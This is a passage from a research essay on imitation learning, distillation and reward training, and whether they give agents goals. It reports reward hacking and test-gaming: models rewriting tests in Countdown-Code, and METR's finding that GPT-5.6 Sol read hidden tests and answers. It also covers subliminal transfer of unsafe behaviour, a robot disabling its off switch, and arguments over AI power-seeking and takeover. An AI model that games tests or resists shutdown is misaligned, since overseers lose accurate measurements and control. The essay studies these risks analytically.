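| *Pong* | 94.9 | 94.4 | 100.9 |
| *Q\*bert* | 147.6 | 122.2 | 155.0 |

Students with 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of its score, respectively, over ten games. One student also learned three games from three teachers and averaged 117% of their scores, while a single DQN trained on rewards from all three games averaged 84%. Another student, four times the size of a teacher, learned ten games and averaged 89% of the teachers' scores.

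The games started from positions that professional players had reached, so the students couldn't replay memorised openings. The results are good evidence that students can acquire their teacher's skill and sometimes surpass it. Rusu and colleagues think distillation smooths out some of the teacher's errors. But we can't tell from the scores whether a student would change its behaviour if points became worthless.

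It also matters whether the student trains on situations from the teacher's play or from its own. Rusu and colleagues recorded only the teacher's play, with 5% random moves for variety. *Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games* (2019) instead used situations from the student's play, so the teacher could supply the right move after a mistake it would never have made itself. This is similar to DAgger, with a network instead of a human labelling the states.

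However, a teacher can be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined language models that trained on their own answers, using a teacher's probabilities as the training signal. With one pair of models, the answers the teacher favoured were more often correct. With another, the teacher also favoured some rare defective answers, and distillation made those answers more common.

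### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

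Success rates can hide this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall that the coin had always stood beside. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But its *critic*, the part that estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values did not clearly change when the coin was visible. So the agent's behaviour and its estimates of future reward suggested two different goals, neither of which was the coin.

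A clone of this agent trained on recordings of ordinary levels should inherit its skill, including on new levels, because the recordings cover so many levels. It would receive no information about the critic, because the recordings contain only the agent's actions. Rusu and colleagues' student networks did receive such information, because their training data included their teachers' estimates of future reward.

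The clone would probably run past a moved coin too. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "run right" and "go to the coin" predict almost the same actions, so the recordings fit both rules. The reward-trained agent learned to run right, probably because that rule is easier to learn, and a similar network trained on the same levels would probably learn it too. A clone with a different design might learn to follow the coin and do better than the original agent.

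When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, reward training produced an agent that was much better at going to the coin. Adding recordings of the original agent in such levels to a clone's data would instead make the clone more likely to ignore the coin, because the cloning loss would go up whenever the clone turned towards a coin that the original agent had ignored.

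A filter for good episodes, like Gato's, wouldn't reverse this. It would discard the episodes in which the teacher missed the coin and keep those in which the coin lay on the teacher's path, so the clone would still see no example of turning back for a coin.

Cloning also can't copy an ability to adapt to outcomes, because the finished agent doesn't have one. Reward training would change the agent's behaviour after enough practice on levels with moved coins, but the finished agent has fixed weights and no memory of earlier frames, so it can't detect during a level that running right has earned nothing. A clone is also a fixed policy, and it can't correct the mistake unless its developers train it with rewards.

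Whether we should call "run right" a goal depends on the definition. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device calculation to scripted paths in a small grid world. A path that always led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, as did a path to its new position. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that followed one fixed route and otherwise moved at random. By this measure, a skilled clone of a misdirected teacher can also count as an agent with the wrong goal. But running through the wall looks more like a habit of movement than an attempt to reach a place.

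### What Gato could have inherited

To train Gato, Reed and colleagues recorded a reward-trained agent called R2D2 playing CoinRun and 15 other games from the same collection. Gato averaged 60.8% of the demonstrators' level on these games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explains that the coin in standard CoinRun is always at the right-hand end. The recordings would therefore fit either goal, reaching the coin or going right. Gato may have inherited the wrong goal from R2D2, and its score on ordinary levels wouldn't show this.

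We could test this by running Gato, R2D2 and a program that only moves right on the same levels, with the coins moved. If Gato and R2D2 miss the same coins, and both collect about as many as the program, Gato has probably inherited its teacher's mistaken goal. If R2D2 turns back for coins and Gato doesn't, the mistake came from copying.

Gato had less to learn from than Rusu and colleagues' students. It received the teachers' chosen actions without their estimates for the alternatives, and it couldn't ask a teacher about situations that its own mistakes created. Reward still shaped its recordings, because its teachers had learned which actions earned reward and the filter then removed their worst episodes. This explains how Gato could become skilled without being rewarded, but Gato has no way to check whether an action still earns reward.

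If Gato did seek outcomes, its teachers' reward training might be the reason, so we couldn't conclude that copying people would have the same effect. VPT's first version is a better test of that because it learned from human players.

### When the teacher sees more than the student

A teacher may act on information that the student never gets. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a set of doors. Suppose there are four. The first gives a reward of 1 and needs a secret code, which never changes. The others need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and which one gives 2 changes from episode to episode.

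The teacher can see which door is good and always opens it. The student can't see this, so it learns to open one of the three at random, for an average reward of $(2 - 2 - 2)/3 = -0.67$. It could earn 1 by learning the code, but the teacher never uses the code, so no demonstration includes it.

In general, the best imitator averages the teacher's policy over all the situations that look the same to the student. This is the mixture formula, with the facts hidden from the student in place of different demonstrators.

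Weihs and colleagues' second example is a corridor with the goal at one end. Suppose each end is ten steps from the starting point, and the student can see only one step ahead. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The averaged policy goes left or right with equal probability at every step until the student is next to one of the ends. This takes 81 steps on average, and reaching the goal takes another 10, for a total of 91. A better policy is to walk to one end and turn round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average.

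The calculation assumes that the student trains in situations that don't reveal where the goal is. If it trained on recordings of the teacher's own walks, a student with memory would treat its own first step as a clue to the goal's location and keep going in the same direction. This self-delusion would help the student, at least until it reached the wrong end.

A teacher that already knows where everything is has no reason to search, so its recordings contain no examples of searching. Even if the teacher was excellent at reaching goals, a clone without that knowledge can therefore be unable to search, a skill that any outcome-seeking agent in its position would need.

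Weihs and colleagues' method imitates the teacher only where the student can reproduce its choices, and trains on reward elsewhere. The student's network has an extra output trained only by imitation, and the weight on imitation falls as the KL divergence between the teacher and this output grows. In the door task, the method scored 1, while imitation alone scored −0.59 and reward training alone scored 0. A simulated robot trained with the method reached a given position in a home 88.2% of the time, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reward training. In a task where the robot had to find an object, the method succeeded 29.9% of the time, against 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for reward training.

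Gato's BabyAI demonstrator had this kind of extra information, but Gato still scored well there, so the difference in information can't have done much harm overall. But two of the three levels where Gato scored below 80% have "unlock" in their names, and it succeeded in only 59% of attempts at one of them. Demonstrations from a bot that already knows where the key is might well include no examples of searching for one, though long tasks are also hard to copy for other reasons.

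### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far we have assumed that a student learns only what the recordings show. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models as follows:

1. They told a language model that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
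2. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the copy about its favourite animal.

Before training, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the model's answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it appeared in up to 50.4% of answers when the model's standard introduction preceded both the training examples and the test questions, and in up to 97.9% when both used an introduction that called the model ChatGPT. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers left the standard introduction out of the test.

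Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's training moves those weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student trains to match these outputs with squared error, its first step is in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

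$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs have nothing to do with wolves. A student that starts from different weights has different derivatives, and the guarantee disappears.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition with small Pythia models trained on sampled numbers. It compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and how much those students gained.

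| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Hidden transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it stayed far below the teacher's score of 97.6%. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

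Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, and concluded that it is a side effect of that technique. But Tang and colleagues found the effect even when they trained all the weights. In their Pythia experiments, artificial lists that preserved only how often each number appeared still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), by contrast, holds that a theory has to explain why the signal is lost when researchers shuffle the numbers.

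For Gato, this hidden route was probably narrow, because its network had a different design from its teachers' and didn't start from their weights. The route matters more when a company distils one model into another with the same design and starting weights. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent inherited its teacher's preference for an unsafe action, although the researchers had used only safe tasks and filtered out records containing suspicious keywords. The student may simply have copied that behaviour. To find out whether it had also acquired a goal, we would have to make the action useless and see whether the student found another way to the same result.

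### Students of models that exploit tests

Some language models, like Gato, were trained to imitate reward-trained agents. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the developers of two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models trained them on about 800,000 samples from the reward-trained DeepSeek-R1, with no reward training of their own. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found stereotyping in 10.5% of distilled models' answers to harmless prompts, against 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, although privacy improved. This comparison doesn't show whether the distilled models learned the stereotypes from their teachers or lost the effects of some earlier training.

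In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tracked cheating from a teacher model to its student. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number by writing a line of code, and a second file tests the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, were cheats that the filter couldn't catch because they had passed the test.

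Students trained on this data almost never cheated at first, as expected of clones of a teacher that rarely cheats. Once Khalifa and colleagues rewarded them for passing, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B quickly began to cheat more, and eventually did so more than 96% of the time. Neither had learned to cheat when trained on the same reward without distillation. Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated, even with distillation. So a student can inherit a tendency too rare to notice in its scores, and whether that tendency grows under reward depends on the student as well as the data.

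The cheating students may have inherited a trick rather than the aim of passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly all its cheats, which was one of o4-mini's methods. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to cheat from reward alone and always changed the target instead. The two models differ in size, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A better experiment would lock the test file and leave the target editable. A student that had learned only the trick would keep trying to rewrite the test, while one that was trying to pass would change the target or solve the problem.

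## Reward training on top of an imitation-trained model

Many developers first clone human behaviour and then reward the clone for results, whereas a student that copies a reward-trained agent never receives a reward itself. If cloning gives a policy only simulated goals, reward training could still make it seek outcomes. VPT is a useful case because its developers reported how the clone played before and after reward training.

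### VPT and the diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues used rewards to train an imitation-trained model with 248 million parameters to make a diamond pickaxe in *Minecraft*. Each attempt lasted ten minutes in a new world, though a proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes to make the pickaxe. They rewarded the model for each item needed to make one.

| Items | Total reward for the full quantity |
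|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 each |
| Coal, torches | 2 each |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 each |
| Three diamonds | 8, with no limit on further diamonds |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8, with no limit on further pickaxes |

For example, each of the first eight logs earned a reward of 1/8, and any more earned nothing. An agent that collected the full quantity of every item up to the iron pickaxe would score 24. Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes (roughly 230,000 hours of play), and the results depended heavily on the starting model.

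| Starting model | Final reward | Items it learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks from broken leaves, never a reliable supply of logs |
| Clone of all the internet videos | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same clone, trained further on videos of new games | About 25 | The whole sequence |

The last agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same objective did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. Baker and colleagues trained each agent only once, but the gaps between the three agents are probably too wide to be due to luck.

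The failure of reward training from random weights applies to VPT's algorithm and to playing with a human's keyboard and mouse controls. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) later reported that an agent called Dreamer found diamonds in every training run without any human data. So imitation isn't the only way to get this skill, but it made the skill learnable in VPT's case.

### Keeping the clone's skills

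The clone had seen players smelt iron in its training videos, but it never got far enough in the game to do so itself. Reward training can erase such a skill before it has earned anything, because each update changes weights that many skills share. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\pi_{\text{clone}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\pi$ is the policy in training. With a high $\rho$, the agent couldn't learn to earn more reward. With a low one, it forgot its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied $\rho$ by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds, which brings it down to about 0.027.

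Without the penalty, the better clone learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already get. It stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. (This run also used a lower learning rate, because the usual rate worked even worse without the penalty.)

Many reinforcement learning methods encourage exploration by rewarding randomness. VPT instead uses a penalty that, when the agent values its options equally, makes it do what players tend to do. Imitating players produces at least some logs and planks, so the agent earns some reward to learn from.

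### Why the broad clone was a poor start

In 2022, Baker and colleagues thought the broad clone failed because it was too unlikely to smelt an ingot even when it had the materials. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories of surprising behaviour by learning systems, gives another explanation. Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, co-wrote the collection.

The VPT researchers report that a quirk in the game's crafting menu could make an item appear in the player's inventory without the player making it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, which left it without the table it needed to make a pickaxe. They suspect that this was the main reason the broad clone did badly. The clone with extra training on new games didn't learn to do this, perhaps because it was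 already much more likely to craft things properly.

The two accounts partly conflict. An agent that mined iron ore must have had working pickaxes, so it can't have relied on phantom items throughout. The retrospective may describe a different run or an earlier stage of training. Both explanations are hypotheses, which could be tested by correcting the reward function and training the broad clone again.

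If the story is right, the phantom table separated having a crafting table from being rewarded for one, which had always happened together. An agent that wanted a pickaxe would have no use for the phantom. But the agent's preference for it doesn't show that it was seeking reward. Reward training strengthens whatever the agent did before a reward, so it would have strengthened a habit of clicking in the menu too. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent abandons the shortcut once it can reach the later items often enough, because using the phantom table then loses it more reward than it gains.

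### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers of language models use a KL penalty for a further purpose, to stop reward training from producing behaviour that nobody wants. Their usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $y$ is a complete behaviour, such as a whole answer or a whole trip, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the imitation-trained model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

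*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, any gain for one behaviour comes out of another. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one to another can't help, so the derivative of the objective must be the same for all of them. That means

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \text{constant},$$

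and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the clone's own policy, with each behaviour multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A behaviour that the clone would never produce stays at zero whatever it earns.

Suppose the robot's designers give a reward of 1 each time a sensor registers its arrival on the dock. On a crowded morning, the operator waits in the corridor on 90% of trips and docks the robot on 9.9%. On the remaining 0.1%, a bad connection makes the operator drive it on and off the dock five times. This produces a reward of 5, although the designers never meant to reward it.

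| Behaviour | Reward | Clone | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 90% | 84% | 68% | 4% |
| Docks once | 1 | 9.9% | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Docks five times | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 93% |

At $\beta = 1$, the three weights are 0.90, 0.099 × 2.72 = 0.27 and 0.001 × 148.4 = 0.15, so the exploit's probability is 0.15/1.32, or about 11%. At $\beta = 0.5$, its factor rises from 148.4 to about 22,000, and it gets most of the probability. Halving the penalty turns an occasional fault into the robot's normal behaviour, and a developer who had tested the robot only at $\beta = 1$ would have had little warning of the change.

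The penalty in VPT runs in the other direction, from the clone to the policy, and this makes a large difference. If we use that direction in the example with a weight of 1, the exploit gets 80% instead of 11%. VPT's version charges the agent for neglecting what players usually do, but very little for adding something they hardly ever do. This makes it suitable for preserving skills and unsuitable for preventing exploits. (VPT applied the penalty to each action and not to whole episodes, so its effect needn't have been this strong.)

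*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the optimal policy under the standard KL-penalised objective has the form of a Bayesian update. The clone is the prior, and the update conditions on the behaviour being good. On this view, reward training only changes how often the policy acts like each of the demonstrators it learned to simulate. This looks a lot like return conditioning.

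But there is a difference in games of chance. In the gambling task, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 took the safe action two thirds of the time, because it counted lucky gambles. A KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 1$ takes the safe action 97% of the time, because it weights each action by its average payout, which it can learn from practice but not from a recording of a lucky gamble.

Real training also doesn't follow the formula exactly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms optimise stand-ins for this objective. Training a network with shared weights may therefore change its behaviour in ways the formula doesn't predict, including in situations where it never received a reward.

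### When the reference policy is only a prediction

In the example, the exploit had a prior of 0.001 because the operator did it once in a thousand trips. If we could trust the operator never to do it, a penalty based on the operator's exact policy would be infinite for the exploit, and no reward could make the robot exploit the sensor. But developers only have a model that predicts that policy from recordings, and a careful predictor gives some probability to any action the recordings don't rule out.

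In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty therefore becomes unreliable for an advanced agent. They show this for a reference policy that is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy, using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of its shortest description.

A simplified case shows why. A Bayesian predictor averages over candidate operators, $\pi_0 = \sum_i w_i \pi_i$, where $w_i$ is the probability that candidate $i$ is the real one. Since $\pi_0$ is always at least $w_i \pi_i$, copying candidate $i$ for a whole episode costs at most

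$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \log \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Now suppose the building opens a new wing that appears in no recording. One candidate operator behaves exactly like the real one everywhere else, but drives on and off the dock all day in the new wing. This candidate fits every recording, so more recordings of the old building won't rule it out.

If its weight is one in a million, the robot can copy it with a total KL divergence of 13.8, however long the day lasts. With 500 dockings at a reward of 1 each, $\beta$ would have to be about 36 before the robot copied it less than half the time. Over 10,000 steps, the divergence averages 0.0014 per step, so someone checking the robot's moves one at a time would see nothing unusual.

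Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. They trained a language model with rewards and a KL penalty and found evidence that their theorem is "plausibly relevant in practice". The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, which real networks only approximate.

Their alternative replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It builds on an imitator that two of them described with Neel Nanda in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). This imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. In the new wing, the plausible candidates make different predictions about the dock, so a robot with this reference policy would have to ask the operator.

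The proposal is still theoretical, because computing such an imitator exactly isn't feasible for large models. It would also exclude good ideas that no demonstrator had. A robot that discovered the service lift would have to leave it alone until someone approved it, but reward training is often used to find such routes.

### Does reinforcement add goal-directedness?

In a reply to a post by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, a commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that a model trained only to predict recordings is somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate goal-directed people to predict them well. But it also has to cover everything people might do, so it doesn't emphasise pursuing goals. The commenter added that repeatedly reinforcing the model's own samples increases its quality and goal-directedness but reduces its diversity.

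The crowded-morning example fits this claim. We can measure maximum entropy goal-directedness with the sensor's reward as the utility. The clone scores 0 because it collects less reward than a robot that picks one of the three behaviours at random. The policy with $\beta = 1$ also scores 0. With $\beta = 0.5$ the score is 0.79, out of a maximum of 1.10. The robot now looks strongly goal-directed, although it has only changed how often it uses the same three behaviours.

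*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2025) describes another way reward training narrows a model. When developers first train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a policy on it, the policy ends up among those that score best under a fairly simple reward model. Training directly on the preference data allows many more policies. A simple reward that explains behaviour is close to what we required of a goal, so training in two stages may favour policies that we can describe as having a goal.

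Experiments in Minecraft provide some evidence that reward training can make an agent's behaviour narrower. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) found that the reward-trained VPT very consistently went to the nearest tree, chopped four logs and worked through the items from there. *GROOT* (2023) reports that this agent had lost most abilities that don't help it reach diamonds, and began by looking for trees wherever the researchers put it. The imitation-trained model it came from was better at exploring.

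*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) allows a comparison of reward training with simply naming the task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, first learns to predict how the game will respond, then to copy players, and finally trains on rewards inside its own simulation of the game. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each version got an item.

| Item | Clone without a task | Clone with a task | After reward training |
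|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The clone that received a task made 169 times as many iron pickaxes as the one that didn't, and reward training raised the rate by a further 72%. So most of the increase came from specifying which behaviour the clone should reproduce. Reward training helped mainly with the later items, where small improvements in many steps add up. Improved skill would explain this pattern, but an agent that had become more intent on diamonds might produce the same figures.

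### Cheating by language models

A fair test in language models would compare one model immediately before and after reward training, with the same prompts. Few published comparisons do this. Khalifa and colleagues came close by tracking cheating on number puzzles as reward training went on. Marks and colleagues' coin experiment compared pretrained and finished versions of a model, but the finished version had received several kinds of further training.

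METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The set has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time.

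METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that revealed the answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

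| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the longest tasks, which suggests that the model often cheated on the tasks that were hardest to complete without cheating.

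Using different tricks to pass different tests resembles plasticity and is better evidence of outcome-seeking than a single trick would be. But METR had no version of the model from before reward training, so the report doesn't show that reward training caused the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol also differs from earlier models in size and data. A more skilled model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, even if both are equally inclined to use them. METR adds that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

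A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have stopped pursuing high scores by forbidden means or become better at hiding its cheating. METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

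### A new goal, a selected goal or better skill

Reward training could change a clone in at least three ways. It could make the clone better at things it already tried to do, make it act on one of its simulated goals more often, or give the network a goal that doesn't depend on predicting anyone. A rising score or a rising rate of cheating is consistent with all three.

We can test whether reward training added a skill by prompting the original imitation-trained model to do the same thing. If a pretrained model cheats as well as the reward-trained one when its prompt describes somebody who cheats, then reward training changed the model's inclination to cheat, not its ability. In Minecraft, we could give both agents the materials for an iron ingot and compare how often they smelt one.

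To test whether selection explains the reward-trained policy, we could sample many episodes from the frozen clone and keep each one with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. By the KL formula, this produces the tilted policy without changing any weights. If the reward-trained policy behaves like the kept samples, both in situations that appeared in reward training and in ones that didn't, selection is enough to explain its behaviour.

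For VPT this would work only in short stretches. In the Dreamer 4 tests, the VPT clone didn't make a single wooden pickaxe in 1,000 episodes, so waiting for it to make a diamond one would be hopeless. Reward training evidently joined many short skills into a sequence that the clone almost never completed, rather than only choosing among whole episodes the clone was already likely to produce.

An agent can complete a connected sequence of steps by following a learned routine, without pursuing a goal. To test whether the reward-trained VPT does this, we could start it with an iron pickaxe and some sticks, facing exposed diamonds, with a tree further away behind it. Each diamond earned more than 20 times as much reward as a log during training. An agent seeking diamonds, a diamond pickaxe or reward should mine the diamonds first, while one that has learned a routine may turn round and chop the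 tree. We would need to check that VPT recognises diamonds and can mine them from where it stands, since it finds them in only a fifth of normal episodes.

Even an agent that mined the diamonds might be simulating a player who wants them. Similarly, some recorded operators may have ducked under the tape at the "no entry" sign, so a reward for docking would make the clone act like them more often. We can test for this by changing the operator shown in the robot's history while keeping the building the same. Suppose the history begins with an operator who stops at three signs in a row. If reward training only made the clone more likely to imitate careless operators, this history should at least partly reverse that change, and the clone should stop at the fourth sign. If it drives past the sign whatever the history shows about the operator, and does so in buildings where it was never rewarded,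 its goal no longer depends on whom it is predicting.

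## Whether imitation-trained agents would seek power as a means

A robot that drives past every "no entry" sign, whichever person's behaviour it is predicting, may have a goal of its own. If so, it may also have *instrumental goals*, which are things such as money, information or staying switched on that an agent seeks because they help with many other goals. For example, a robot that wants to reach the dock has a reason to keep its wheels working, get keys to locked doors and avoid being switched off on the way.

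The argument that outcome-seekers tend to pursue power is that they choose actions for their results, and more resources and control make most results more likely. A good enough planner would therefore try to gain resources and control whatever it ultimately wants, and a very capable one might try to take control away from people.

How well this works depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose our robot scores a point for each day it docks, and each day there is a 1% chance that staff switch it off permanently. It could instead spend its first day disabling the switch, and we assume it would always succeed.

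| Days the robot cares about | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 999 |

Disabling the switch earns the robot more points only if it plans at least 14 days ahead. A clone of an operator who never touched the switch should leave it alone over any period, because the clone predicts what the operator would do instead of adding up points.

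People save money, seek promotion and collect useful contacts as means to other goals, and a good clone of people will copy some of this. So the question is whether the clone would seek much more power than people do.

### Cohen and Hutter's case

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that imitation-trained agents very likely wouldn't seek power as a means. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor and easily distinguished imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

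They contrast imitation with reinforcement learning and other methods that produce long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction needs a very careful argument, because training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person.

The claim concerns only extinction after a complete takeover, so it does not rule out an imitator committing fraud or abusing a position of power, as some people do.

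It also depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the imitation is faithful, including in situations where the system could gain a great deal of power. The robot policies that reached for a bottle's old position did not imitate faithfully in unfamiliar situations, but they failed by repeating useless movements, such as closing a gripper on empty space. These movements don't help a robot gain control of anything, so ordinary errors of imitation probably make a takeover less likely.

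The second assumption is that the demonstrators are people. Most of Gato's were reward-trained programs. If a program has learned to disable its own off switch, we can't infer much about its clone from what people have never done. The third assumption is that nobody trains the clone on reward afterwards. VPT's first version meets both of these assumptions, but the version that made diamond pickaxes doesn't meet the third.

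### What people would do with total control

Matthew Barnett objected in a 2024 comment on Grilo's forum post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), which shared a draft of the paper. He points out that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, which doesn't show that nobody would want to. We have no data on what people do when they suddenly acquire that much power, so we can't be sure what a faithful imitation of them would do either.

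Grilo replied that very few people pursue that much power. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to get $10 trillion, because the extra money would add little to their happiness. Grilo added that people usually gain power gradually, and a good imitator would too. Barnett answered that the gradual pace reflects people's abilities, not their wishes. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the ability to get and spend it.

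This weakens the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument more than the second. Nobody has taken control, but that is poor evidence about a system with abilities that nobody has had. It still seems likely that few people would accept extinction, and Barnett agrees, but this is an extrapolation from how people behave with much less power. Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't cover the possibility that a clone takes control and rules badly without killing anyone.

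Barnett accepts the paper's conclusion, but for a different reason. He doubts that imitation would give a system such extreme power, and he warns against relying on a system's weakness as a long-term safety strategy.

Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want mass death, and that imitating them could be an extinction risk. Grilo replied that such groups won't be training the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate most people. That answers the worry about who trains a model, but a user might still bring out a dangerous character just by giving the clone the right history. The danger would also depend on the character's skill, because a clone that faithfully imitates someone who wants mass death but doesn't know how to cause it wouldn't know how either.

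### Krueger's unbounded planner

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gave an argument that an imitator might plan further than the people it copied:

1. A flexible model with a preference for simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning.
2. It shouldn't be expected to learn exactly the right process.
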